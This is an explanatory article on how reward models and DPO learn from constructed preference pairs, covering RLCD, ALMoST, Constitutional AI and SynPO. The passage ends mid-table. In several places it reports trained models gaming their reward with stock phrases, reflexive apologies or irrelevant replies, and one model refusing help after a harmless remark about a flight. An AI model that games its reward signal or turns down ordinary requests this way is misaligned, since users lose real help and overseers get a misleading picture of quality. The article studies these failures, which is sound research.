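# What reward models learn when the preferred answer is defined by how it was made

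## Preference pairs, reward models and labels that come from the recipe

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, meant to measure how good the response is. Developers of language models use it as a cheap substitute for human judgement, mostly to steer further training. To build one, they collect preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The reward model usually starts as a language model with one extra layer on top, and training adjusts it to score the chosen response above the rejected one.

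In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer first trains a model to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning, SFT). The developer then asks people to compare pairs of the model's answers, fits a reward model to their choices, and trains the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so many developers have another model do the comparing, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimate that even GPT-4o's labels for one open dataset, built from 271,000 prompts, cost about $10,000.

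Labelling preference pairs takes less work if one skips the comparison. If a procedure is supposed to improve answers, one can mark its output as chosen and the raw output as rejected. But such procedures change more than quality. A refined answer tends to be longer, more detailed and more heavily formatted than the draft, and to follow the style of the model that refined it. A reward model trained on these pairs may therefore learn to recognise refined answers rather than better ones.

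### The Bradley-Terry loss

Nearly all the work on preference pairs rests on a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \sigma(s_A-s_B)$$

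Here $A$ and $B$ are two responses to the same prompt, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are their hidden scores. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of two points gives 0.88.

To train a reward model, one makes the observed labels as probable as possible under this formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the resulting loss, with slightly different letters, as

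$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses, $\phi$ stands for the adjustable weights of the network, $r_\phi$ is the score the network computes, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. With natural logarithms, a pair whose two responses score the same contributes 0.69 to the loss. If the chosen response leads by two points the contribution falls to 0.13, and if it trails by two points it rises to 2.13.

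The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) usefully describes this loss as logistic regression on reward differences. Only differences within a prompt matter, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Logistic regression puts weight on whatever separates the two classes, and nothing in the formula marks one difference between $y_c$ and $y_r$ as the relevant one.

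### DPO and the implicit reward

The last stage of RLHF, reinforcement learning, is hard to get right and takes a lot of compute. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs.

The derivation starts from the goal that RLHF already has, which is to earn a high reward without drifting too far from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The language model that strikes the best balance has a known form:

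$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives to that response, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and far too large to compute. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which comes out as $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, and put that into the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is the DPO loss:

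$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_c)-h_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the language model being trained, and $\theta$ is its weights. The loss is the reward-model loss with the network's score $r_\phi$ replaced by the implicit reward $h_\theta$, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under $\pi_\theta$ to its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made a response about twenty times as probable as it was under the reference model, its implicit reward is about 0.3. A language model trained with DPO can therefore also score responses, whereas RLHF uses a separate reward model.

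### Judged pairs and constructed pairs

Both losses take the labels as given. In a judged pair, a person, a model or a scoring model has compared the two responses. In a constructed pair, the label is assigned without any comparison, based on how each response was produced.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows the contrast most clearly in its notation. It describes four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. In two of them, a judge picked the winner from each pair of answers. In the third, the losing answer is a raw output of the model in training, and the winning answer is a stronger model's revision of it. In the fourth, the winner is an answer the stronger model wrote itself. The judge appears only in the equations for the first two datasets. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase "by construction"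 for labels that come from the recipe, and the term fits all of the recipes below.

| Recipe | Chosen response | Rejected response | What else can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refine | A model's rewrite of an answer | A first answer, or an earlier model's answer | Length, detail, the rewriter's phrasing |
| Fuse | One answer merged from several | One of the single answers | Length, coverage, the merging model's style |
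| Edit | A lightly revised answer | The same answer before revision | Small additions, the editor's word choice |
| Worsen | The original answer | A deliberately damaged version | Traces of the damage |
| Contrast prompts | Answer to a prompt that asks for good behaviour | Answer to a prompt that asks for bad behaviour | Tone, words picked up from the prompt |
| Large over small | A larger model's answer | A smaller model's answer | Length, formatting habits |

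The people who use these recipes mostly know that the labels are rough. Geng and colleagues, who pair a larger model with a smaller one from the same family, call model size a noisy proxy because the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer. Yang and colleagues advise keeping the two contrasting prompts nearly identical, with as little as one word changed, such as "harmless" for "harmful", so that the answers differ as little as possible in unrelated ways. A follow-up method, *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024), adds a score from the model itself because contrasting prompts alone do not guarantee a better "positive" answer.

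Many real datasets blur the line between constructed and judged labels by adding a score. *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a refinement method in which the recipe decides which answer is chosen, but a small scoring model then discards pairs without a large gap in score. This filter removes many of the pairs where refinement achieved nothing, though any bias toward length in the scoring model also affects which pairs are kept.

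Preference labels from judges are also biased. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) lists length and formatting among the superficial features that sway model judges. But a judge that favors long answers can still pick the short one when the long one is plainly wrong, which a recipe can't do because it sets the label by how each answer was made.

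### Why the label cannot tell you what was learned

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues print a pair that shows the difficulty. A user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asks how relevant the example "A restaurant in Paris" is to it. The raw output from Llama-3-8B-Instruct gives the number in Paris as two in one line and three in the next. GPT-4-turbo's revision corrects the two to a three, but it also drops a closing question to the user and adds a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital". The label records that the revision is better. A reward model trained on this pair may learn to favor correct counting, as desired, but favoring remarks like the one about Paris would lower the loss just as well.

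One pair like that does little harm, but even a tiny incidental difference can cause trouble when it recurs across the dataset. Geng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three bold section headers and the rejected one had two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headers per answer before training to 81.1 afterwards, and it turned nearly every word into a header. With the labels reversed, the average fell to 1.1, and with three headers on both sides it barely moved (6.1). The header count was the intended target in this experiment, but the training procedure would have been identical if the difference had been an accident of the recipe.

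In an invented example, a held-out test set contains 1,000 constructed pairs in which the refined answer is always marked chosen. The refined answer is actually better in 80% of the pairs and longer in 95%. A scorer that only counts words and prefers the longer answer agrees with the label 95% of the time, while a scorer that judges quality perfectly agrees 80% of the time. The word counter therefore scores higher on held-out accuracy, the usual measure.

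Suppose also that length and quality vary independently, which the two percentages alone do not settle. Then the pairs divide like this:

| | Refined answer is longer | Refined answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Refined answer is better | 760 | 40 |
| Refined answer is worse | 190 | 10 |

In 770 pairs the longer answer is also the better one, so the two scorers return the same verdict and the pairs cannot tell them apart. All the information sits in the other 230, where length and quality disagree. (Without the independence assumption the number could be anything from 150 to 250.)

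Pulling out those 230 pairs isn't enough, because their labels still come from the recipe. The refined answer is the longer one in 190 of them, so against the original labels the word counter scores 83% on the pairs meant to expose it, and the perfect judge scores 17%. Somebody has to compare the answers again and relabel the pairs, and against the new labels the word counter gets all 230 wrong. The alternative is to test on pairs from another source, such as two raw outputs from one model, compared by people, with the better answer longer about half the time. The word counter scores about 50% on those pairs. Counterfactual tests deliberately create disagreements like those in the 230 pairs by changing one feature of an answer and keeping the rest the same.

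A reward model can learn from both signals at once. If its only inputs were which answer is longer and which is better, the Bradley-Terry loss would be lowest with a weight of 2.94 on length and 1.39 on quality, so the model would prefer the longer answer whenever the two signals disagree. Using quality alone lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.50, using length alone lowers it to 0.20, and using both lowers it to 0.16. Adding quality to length helps only slightly because length already sorts most of the pairs. A real network probably relies on length even more, because length is very easy to detect and quality has to be inferred.

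The example also contains a warning sign that needs no new labels. If a recipe produces a better answer 80% of the time, a scorer that judges only quality cannot exceed 80% accuracy on its pairs, so a reward model that reaches 90% is using something besides quality. This could be length or another feature. Curci and colleagues derive how accurately any single feature predicts the label from how often it appears in each generator's answers. The problem persists when the reward model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *RightDiff* that training such models only for correct verdicts encourages shortcuts like verbosity and formatting.

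### When length is part of quality

Extra length sometimes makes an answer better. If someone asks how to reset a router, adding "write down your current settings first" makes the answer longer and more useful. A sentence about the vital role of routers in modern life only makes it longer. A rough test is to delete the additional text and ask whether the reader has lost anything they needed. The result depends on the prompt. Detail that helps in a tutorial is a fault in a summary, and a numbered list suits a sequence of steps better than a yes-or-no question.

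Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the two cases experimentally. They split the quality of an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimated with conditional entropy. GPT-4 compared variants of its own answers to the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval benchmark. Detailed answers beat normal ones, which beat concise ones. But an answer pasted three times in a row lost to the same answer given once, and answers padded with broad, unrelated detail lost heavily. GPT-4 therefore seems to have rewarded the content that usually comes with length, not length alone.

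Having GPT-4 judge GPT-4's answers cannot show whether readers want that content. Hu and colleagues give an example, on whether a tweet is offensive, where GPT-4 chose the verbose answer and people chose the concise one. They also raised GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70% just by prompting it for detailed, relevant and logical answers. Some of that gain is presumably real helpfulness, but it is hard to tell how much from a win rate.

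Curci and colleagues set a stricter standard. They treat length, formatting and other style markers as spurious, and require that none of them carry any information about which answer was chosen. This seems right for a bullet-point habit, but it is too strict for length. If refined answers are longer partly because they include a step the draft left out, then a dataset in which length doesn't predict the choice has lost some of the pairs that teach completeness. A better standard would target only the length that the recipe adds and the reader does not need. In the invented example, this unneeded length is clearest in the 190 pairs where the refined answer is longer and worse.

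### How far DPO results carry over to explicit reward models

Much of the evidence on constructed pairs comes from DPO, because DPO takes little compute to run. Those results may not apply to reward models in general, even though DPO and reward models share a loss. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the best reason for caution.

One study trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same starting models, on the same data and with the same loss. The two types differed only in how they compute the score. An explicit reward model applies a linear layer to the hidden representation of the whole response, a vector of numbers that tends to encode meaning. An implicit reward model computes the score from the probabilities of the particular tokens (words and word fragments) in the response.

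In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that expressed agreement and four rejected ones that expressed disagreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%. This is far below chance, which means that training had led the implicit models to rank paraphrased disagreement above paraphrased agreement.

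Their analysis explains how this can happen. If the hidden representations are held fixed, one training step on a pair raises the explicit score of a new response when its representation is more closely aligned with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's. The change in the implicit reward depends on the same comparison, but with coefficients that depend on which tokens the responses share and can be negative. Raising the implicit reward of one sentence can therefore lower that of another sentence with the same meaning.

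The results on realistic data are less dramatic and more mixed. With six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of AI-judged pairs, the average accuracies were:

| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback test set | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

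The last row shows the opposite result, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. They do rule out one popular explanation for the implicit reward's weakness, that a DPO model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. On a graph puzzle whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find, implicit reward models recognised correct solutions 99.3% of the time but never produced one.

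Earlier work agrees in part. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found explicit and implicit rewards about equally accurate on data like the training data. Under distribution shift, the implicit reward was less accurate, by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The two papers therefore disagree about how the rewards compare on familiar data, and about whether a change of subject hurts the implicit reward. On a recent benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), the implicit reward of one DPO model picks the right answer in 55% of pairs, compared with 62% to 70% for several explicit reward models of similar size, but those models also differ in their training data.

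This means that if a DPO model trained on constructed pairs learns to reward one generator's favourite phrases, that is weak evidence that an explicit reward model would do the same. Explicit models may still learn to reward length or layout. Razin and colleagues' tests have little bearing on this, because a paraphrase replaces the words but probably leaves length and layout much as they were. Their models also learned from judged pairs, so the gap between DPO and explicit reward models may not be the same size when the label follows a recipe.

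Most DPO experiments report how the trained language model writes, or how often it wins comparisons, rather than how its implicit reward ranks a pair. These results can differ greatly. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained on human-judged dialogues in which the chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5%. The DPO model's answers were roughly twice as long as either. A preference for length that is too slight to notice in a ranking test can become very noticeable in the model's writing. An explicit reward model can be checked for this preference before anyone optimises a language model against it, but, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out, a DPO implicit reward exists only after training.

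## Labels set by the prompt or the model: RLCD and ALMoST against AI judging

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) describes a training method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model revises its own answers and the revisions serve as SFT targets. For harmlessness, the reward model learns from pairs that another model has judged. The method is sometimes wrongly credited as the source of the refine recipe, which marks a model's revised answer as chosen and its draft as rejected.

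### The two stages of Constitutional AI

The SFT stage starts with a model trained only to be helpful and a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. Bai and colleagues then told the model to criticise its answer in light of a written principle and rewrite it. In the rewrite, the model calls the hacking an invasion of privacy and advises against it. They ran four rounds of this on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. They then trained a fresh pretrained model to imitate the revisions and ordinary helpful answers, but not the original drafts.

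In the reinforcement learning stage, the new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate language model read both, labelled (A) and (B), together with a principle such as "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" The probabilities it gave to the two letters became the label. Bai and colleagues mixed these pairs with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained the reward model on the combined data. Both answers in a harmlessness pair came from the same model and prompt, so the label could not be based on how they were made. Later papers call this AI-judged baseline RLAIF.

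Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), an open replication, shows how the confusion spreads. It pairs each revision with its draft, marks the revision as chosen, and attributes the idea to Anthropic's paper. DPO on those pairs had no visible effect. With or without it, the model avoided undesirable output on all ten test prompts, and on five of them when a jailbreak came first. However, ten prompts are too few to reveal a modest difference.

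Bai and colleagues scored the drafts and revisions with reward models trained on human judgements. With each round of revision, the average harmlessness score rose and the average helpfulness score fell. These scores suggest that "the revision is better" would have been a reasonable label for teaching harmlessness but a poor one for teaching helpfulness.

Anthropic's model, trained with AI-judged pairs, also learned shortcuts. When reinforcement learning ran too long, it began to put stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" into most of its answers to hostile prompts. Zhang's (2025) small-scale replication with Llama 3-8B, *Constitution or Collapse?*, cut the success rate of attacks by 40.8% but lowered helpfulness by 9.8%, and the final DPO model showed clear signs of collapse.

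### How RLCD replaces the judge

RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation) keeps Anthropic's reinforcement learning stage but does not use an AI judge. Yang and colleagues make two copies of a conversation that ends where the assistant should reply. Just before the reply, they insert a short description in parentheses, such as "harmless, helpful response" in one copy and "harmful, unhelpful response" in the other. A language model writes one reply to each copy. The reply to the positive prompt counts as chosen, regardless of its content. Reward-model training and reinforcement learning then follow as usual.

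One of their examples shows why they expected RLCD to beat AI judging. A user wants to make a damaging claim about somebody. Two ordinary replies from LLaMA-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, both went along with the plan, so the judge had to choose between two bad answers. It preferred one by 0.577 to 0.422. RLCD's prompts produced clearly different replies. The positive prompt led to a warning that the claim was probably false and could have serious consequences, and the negative prompt led to "By all means, please do".

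Yang and colleagues tested the method on harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines, with about 40,000 prompts for each. LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B wrote the pairs, and in the RLAIF baseline the same model also judged them. The model in training was always LLaMA-7B. A second baseline, context distillation, applied SFT to the positive replies alone. GPT-4 then compared 1,000 answers per matchup and preferred RLCD's this often:

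| RLCD against | Model that wrote the pairs | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 7B | 84.8% | 85.4% | 78.5% |
| Context distillation | 7B | 69.7% | 89.5% | 71.8% |
| RLAIF | 30B | 60.3% | 47.8% | 35.9% |
| Context distillation | 30B | 64.5% | 74.9% | 62.2% |

RLCD's large lead over RLAIF at 7B had mostly disappeared at 30B. Human raters, who scored 200 examples per matchup, also found the two nearly tied at 30B. They disagreed with GPT-4 about the outlines, giving RLCD a slight edge (4.76 to 4.24, on a scale where the two scores add up to nine).

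### Better labels, slightly better reward models

Yang and colleagues also tested the reward models themselves on 2,000 pairs that people had labelled. They used a separate reward model, trained on human preferences, to estimate how many of the training labels were right.

| Training pairs | Harmlessness: labels right | Harmlessness: reward model agrees with people | Helpfulness: labels right | Helpfulness: reward model agrees with people |
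|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, 7B | 44% | 35.6% | 56% | 60.6% |
| RLCD, 7B | 54% | 52.4% | 68% | 64.4% |
| RLAIF, 30B | 46% | 45.7% | 66% | 66.2% |
| RLCD, 30B | 60% | 55.9% | 74% | 66.7% |

On harmlessness, the AI judge that RLCD was compared with did worse than chance. Yang and colleagues suspect that a small model asked which answer is "less harmful" may react to the word "harmful" and pick the more harmful one. When they put worked examples in the judge's prompt, agreement at 30B rose to 57.0%, just above RLCD's. But the language model trained on those judgements learned to give a stock reply. When a user mentioned having just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta, it apologised and said it wasn't sure how to help.

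On helpfulness at 30B, RLCD's labels were right 8 percentage points more often than the judge's, but its reward model agreed with people only half a point more often. Part of the reason may be that contrasting prompts yield easy pairs, a drawback that Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The reward model may also have partly learned features that separate the two prompts but mean little elsewhere. The accuracies alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

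To isolate the effect of the labels, Yang and colleagues kept RLCD's response pairs unchanged and had LLaMA relabel them. With 7B models, GPT-4 preferred the original RLCD over the relabelled version in 86% to 89% of comparisons on the three main measures. With 30B models, the figures were 54.6% for harmlessness, 47.3% for helpfulness and 36.4% for outlines. So RLCD's own labels were much better than a weak judge's but no better overall than a moderately good one's.

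Another control generated both RLAIF answers with the positive prompt. RLCD still won 81% to 90% of comparisons on the main measures, so its advantage seems to come from the contrast between its prompts. Neither control separates the effect of quality from that of artifacts, because RLCD's paired answers could still differ in length or tone.

### Why the two prompts should look alike

Yang and colleagues say the two prompts should be nearly identical, which competes with the need for a clear contrast in the desired trait. They advise that similarity often deserves more attention than the strength of the contrast.

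A simplified model in their appendix helps to explain why. Suppose the harmlessness of an answer follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, and the positive prompt moves the centre of the curve up by $\Delta$. The difference between two independent answers then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the recipe's label is right with probability

$$P(\text{label is right}) = \Phi\big(\Delta/\sqrt{2}\big)$$

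where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Yang and colleagues use the model to argue for RLCD. A judge whose reading of each answer is off by about one standard deviation labels 75% of ordinary pairs correctly, but only 52.8% of pairs whose answers are nearly equal (within 0.2). With $\Delta=3$, the recipe labels 57.4% of such close pairs correctly, because the answer from the better prompt is still a little more likely to be the better one.

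The same formula applies to any other feature the prompts shift. If the positive prompt also lengthens answers by one standard deviation, the chosen answer is the longer one in 76% of pairs. The intended shift can be smaller than that. The 54% label accuracy for harmlessness at 7B corresponds to a $\Delta$ of only 0.14, and the 74% for helpfulness at 30B to 0.91. (These are probably underestimates, since the reward model that checked the labels also makes mistakes.) On the harmlessness pairs, any other feature that the prompts shifted by more than about 0.14 standard deviations would have predicted the label better than harmlessness did. Matching the wording of the prompts reduces these side effects.

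Matching the two prompts closely cannot remove every shortcut. Early versions of RLCD's harmlessness prompts mentioned politeness more often, and the model quickly learned to open most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", which raised its reward. Yang and colleagues deleted many of those mentions. Closer matching would not have helped, because politeness was one of the traits the prompts asked for. In another run, the prompts asked only for harmlessness, and the model often avoided harm by giving irrelevant replies.

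Length is harder to control, since "helpful" and "unhelpful" are nearly the same word but may call for replies of very different lengths. After training on pairs generated by a 7B model, RLCD's answers to helpfulness prompts averaged 118 tokens, against 35 for RLAIF and 34 for context distillation. When asked what Thomas Edison invented, the context-distillation model answered "The light bulb." RLCD's model wrote about 130 words, mentioning the phonograph and the power grid but also crediting Edison with the video camera. Yang and colleagues present this answer as clearly more comprehensive. It is, but a reward for length would have produced the same kind of paragraph.

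Length does not explain all the results. With pairs generated by the 30B model, RLCD's outlines were much longer than RLAIF's (139 tokens against 89), yet GPT-4 preferred RLAIF's. On harmlessness, RLCD's replies were slightly shorter (73 tokens against 78) and won. The doubt about length is greatest for helpfulness with 7B pairs, where RLCD had its biggest win over RLAIF and its answers were more than three times as long.

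### ALMoST: ranking answers by who wrote them

In May 2023, two months before RLCD, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, fixed the labels by a rule of thumb about the generator. A larger model should beat a smaller one, more example conversations in the prompt should beat fewer, and better examples should beat worse ones. They called the resulting system ALMoST. Its five generators answered each of about 10,000 prompts, and every pair took its label from this ranking:

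| Rank | Model | Example conversations in the prompt | Wins against Alpaca-7B, out of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LLaMA-30B | 3, "Faithful" set | 77 |
| 2 | LLaMA-30B | 5, standard set | 39 |
| 3 | LLaMA-13B | 3, standard set | 17 |
| 4 | LLaMA-7B | 3, standard set | 12 |
| 5 | LLaMA-7B | 1, standard set | 12 |

The last column shows how each generator fared when GPT-4 compared it with Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. These results broadly support the ranking, although the bottom two places look interchangeable. The examples mattered most. LLaMA-7B won 52 comparisons with the Faithful set, while a model four times its size won 39 with the standard set.

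But Kim and colleagues wrote the Faithful set to demonstrate longer answers, with attention to formatting. In the standard set, a user asks whether it matters to salt the water for spaghetti, and the assistant replies with a short clarifying question. In the Faithful set it replies with a numbered list of four points. The top-ranked generator therefore differed from the rest in length and layout by design, and GPT-4, which confirmed the ranking, tends to prefer detailed answers, as Hu and colleagues found. (Geng and colleagues later dropped the examples and kept only model size, for DPO.)

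Because the ranking was often wrong for a particular pair, Kim and colleagues added two filters. The first is a heuristic filter that discards responses with phrases such as "I don't know" and pairs whose chosen response is suspiciously short. The chosen response must be longer than the rejected one or longer than $M-S/2$, where $M$ and $S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the five answers. The second filter keeps a pair only if a reward model trained on votes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange also scores the chosen response higher. About 13,700 pairs remained.

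For one question about South America, the top-ranked answer added 410 million Spanish speakers to 17.7 million and got 537 million. It ranked above "Spanish is the most common language in South America." The heuristic filter removed an "I don't know" answer from this group but had no rule for catching arithmetic errors.

Kim and colleagues tested the reward model on human-judged pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, next to a baseline that always picks the longer response:

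| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always pick the longer response | 59.4% |
| Reward model trained on StackExchange votes | 63.7% |
| Reward model trained on ALMoST pairs | 65.2% |
| Same, without the StackExchange filter | 63.3% |
| Same, without the heuristic filter | 55.5% |
| Reward model trained on 11,738 human-judged pairs | 65.2% |
| Reward model trained on 43,835 human-judged pairs | 71.8% |

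Matching nearly 12,000 human judgements with no new human labels was a good result for 2023. The filtered model also beats the baseline that always picks the longer response, but this does not establish Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the heuristic filter keeps the reward model from falling into length bias. Leaving ties aside, a model could reach 65.2% accuracy while picking the longer response in 94% of the pairs, if it were right on every pair where people preferred the longer response and on 14% of the others. Ruling this out requires the accuracy on pairs where people preferred the shorter response.

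The length test also has the drawback of making length a better predictor of the label, because it discards only pairs whose chosen response is no longer than the rejected one. Many of the discarded pairs were surely mislabelled. In one, "What would you like to know?" ranked above a fact about the moon. But the filter strengthened the link with length while improving the labels, and both changes could have contributed to the roughly ten points of accuracy it added.

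Kim and colleagues' other tests are harder to pass by judging length alone. The reward model picked the better response in 76.0% of 221 comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, though this result would be more informative with a length baseline for this test too. The researchers warned human raters not to mistake length for quality, and the raters preferred the final language model to Alpaca in 55.0% of comparisons.

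### Later tests of the recipes

Hardly anyone would now use a 2023 LLaMA model as a judge, so RLCD's large wins at 7B are mainly of historical interest. Two 2024 papers retested the method with stronger generators.

In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Google's PaLM 2-L produce the pairs and trained four small reward models on each of three tasks. RLCD's pairs gave higher accuracy than RLAIF's in all 12 cases, by 2 to 11 percentage points, but lower accuracy than the datasets' original training pairs. So RLCD's advantage over RLAIF did not depend on LLaMA-7B. But on the one dataset where they compared lengths, RLCD's chosen responses were mostly longer than its rejected ones, so we can't tell from the accuracies how much the reward models relied on length.

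Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, object that RLCD's responses are off-policy, meaning they differ from what the language model will write during reinforcement learning. To get a clear contrast without RLCD's special prompts, they sample 64 answers to one ordinary prompt, score them with an existing reward model, and keep the best and worst as a pair. On a summarisation task, this raised the reward model's accuracy from 70.9% to 72.5%, whereas labelling two random answers in the same way lowered it to 70.2%. In their tests, their method also beat adding RLCD or RLAIF pairs.

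Shen and colleagues found the reverse order, with RLCD ahead of West-of-N in every comparison. Each team reported its own method as the best, and the setups differ too much to say which order is right. On artifacts, West-of-N has the cleaner design, because both answers come from the same model and prompt. But if the existing reward model scores long answers higher, the best and worst of 64 will probably differ in length more than two random answers would.

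## Refined answers over first drafts: SynPO

SynPO (Synthetic Preference Optimization) is built around the refine recipe. Dong and colleagues designed SynPO to let a small language model improve over several rounds by training on preference pairs made mostly from its own answers. SynPO has no explicit reward model, so its results show how the trained language model writes and are only indirect evidence of what its implicit reward favours.

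### How SynPO builds its pairs

Dong and colleagues began with Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, two open models that had already gone through SFT on chat data. They took 18,000 seed prompts from UltraFeedback and had GPT-4 Turbo answer them. Each round of SynPO then runs as follows:

1. The current model answers the seed prompts. A copy of the initial model, called the response improver, learns by SFT to turn these answers into GPT-4 Turbo's answers to the same prompts.
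2. A prompt generator, trained from the same initial model, writes about 50,000 new prompts from random keywords.
3. The current model answers the new prompts and the improver rewrites its answers. The rewrites become the chosen responses.
4. The initial model's answers to the new prompts become the rejected responses.
5. A scoring model rates both responses, and a pair stays only if the rewrite leads by a set margin.
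6. The initial model trains on 10,000 of the surviving pairs plus those from earlier rounds, and the result is the current model for the next round.

In the first round, the initial model writes both the rejected response and the draft that is rewritten into the chosen response, so the two differ only in the rewriting. After that, the improver rewrites drafts from a better model, while the rejected response still comes from the initial one. By the fourth round, the drafts come from a model that has had three rounds of training.

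The improver is also trained more to replace answers than to correct them, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the target answers without seeing the drafts. Dong and colleagues call the resulting paraphrasing inevitable and suggest training the improver on minor edits written by a stronger model. The improver's answers are also longer partly because it is prompted for "comprehensive detail" as well as corrected errors.

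The labels depend partly on the scoring model's judgment, but the scoring model can only remove pairs, not swap their labels. In every remaining pair, the improver wrote the chosen response and the initial model wrote the rejected one. Any feature that reliably identifies the improver's writing, such as the way GPT-4 Turbo opens an answer or lays out a list, therefore predicts the label just as reliably.

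### Training with SimPO

For the training itself, Dong and colleagues used SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), a relative of DPO that drops the reference model and corrects for length. Its score and loss are

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)-\gamma\big)\Big]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the chosen response should lead. The score is $\beta$ times the average log probability per token. Dong and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1.6 and tried values of $\beta$ from 2 to 12. With $\beta=10$, the chosen response clears the margin when its tokens are on average about 17% more probable than those of the rejected response.

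DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a long response can accumulate a larger score. SimPO averages over tokens instead, which removes that advantage, and *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025) cites this length normalisation as a reason for using SimPO on data with many long responses. But a model trained with SimPO can still learn to write long answers. The choices that lengthen an answer, such as starting another paragraph or adding a list item, are themselves tokens, and training makes them more probable if they are typical of the chosen responses.

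### The results and the baselines

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with answers by GPT-4 Turbo. Arena-Hard uses 500 harder prompts and an older GPT-4 as the opponent, again with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. All figures are win rates in percent, and LC stands for length-controlled:

| Training data | Mistral: LC | Mistral: raw | Mistral: Arena-Hard | Llama3: LC | Llama3: raw | Llama3: Arena-Hard |
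|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
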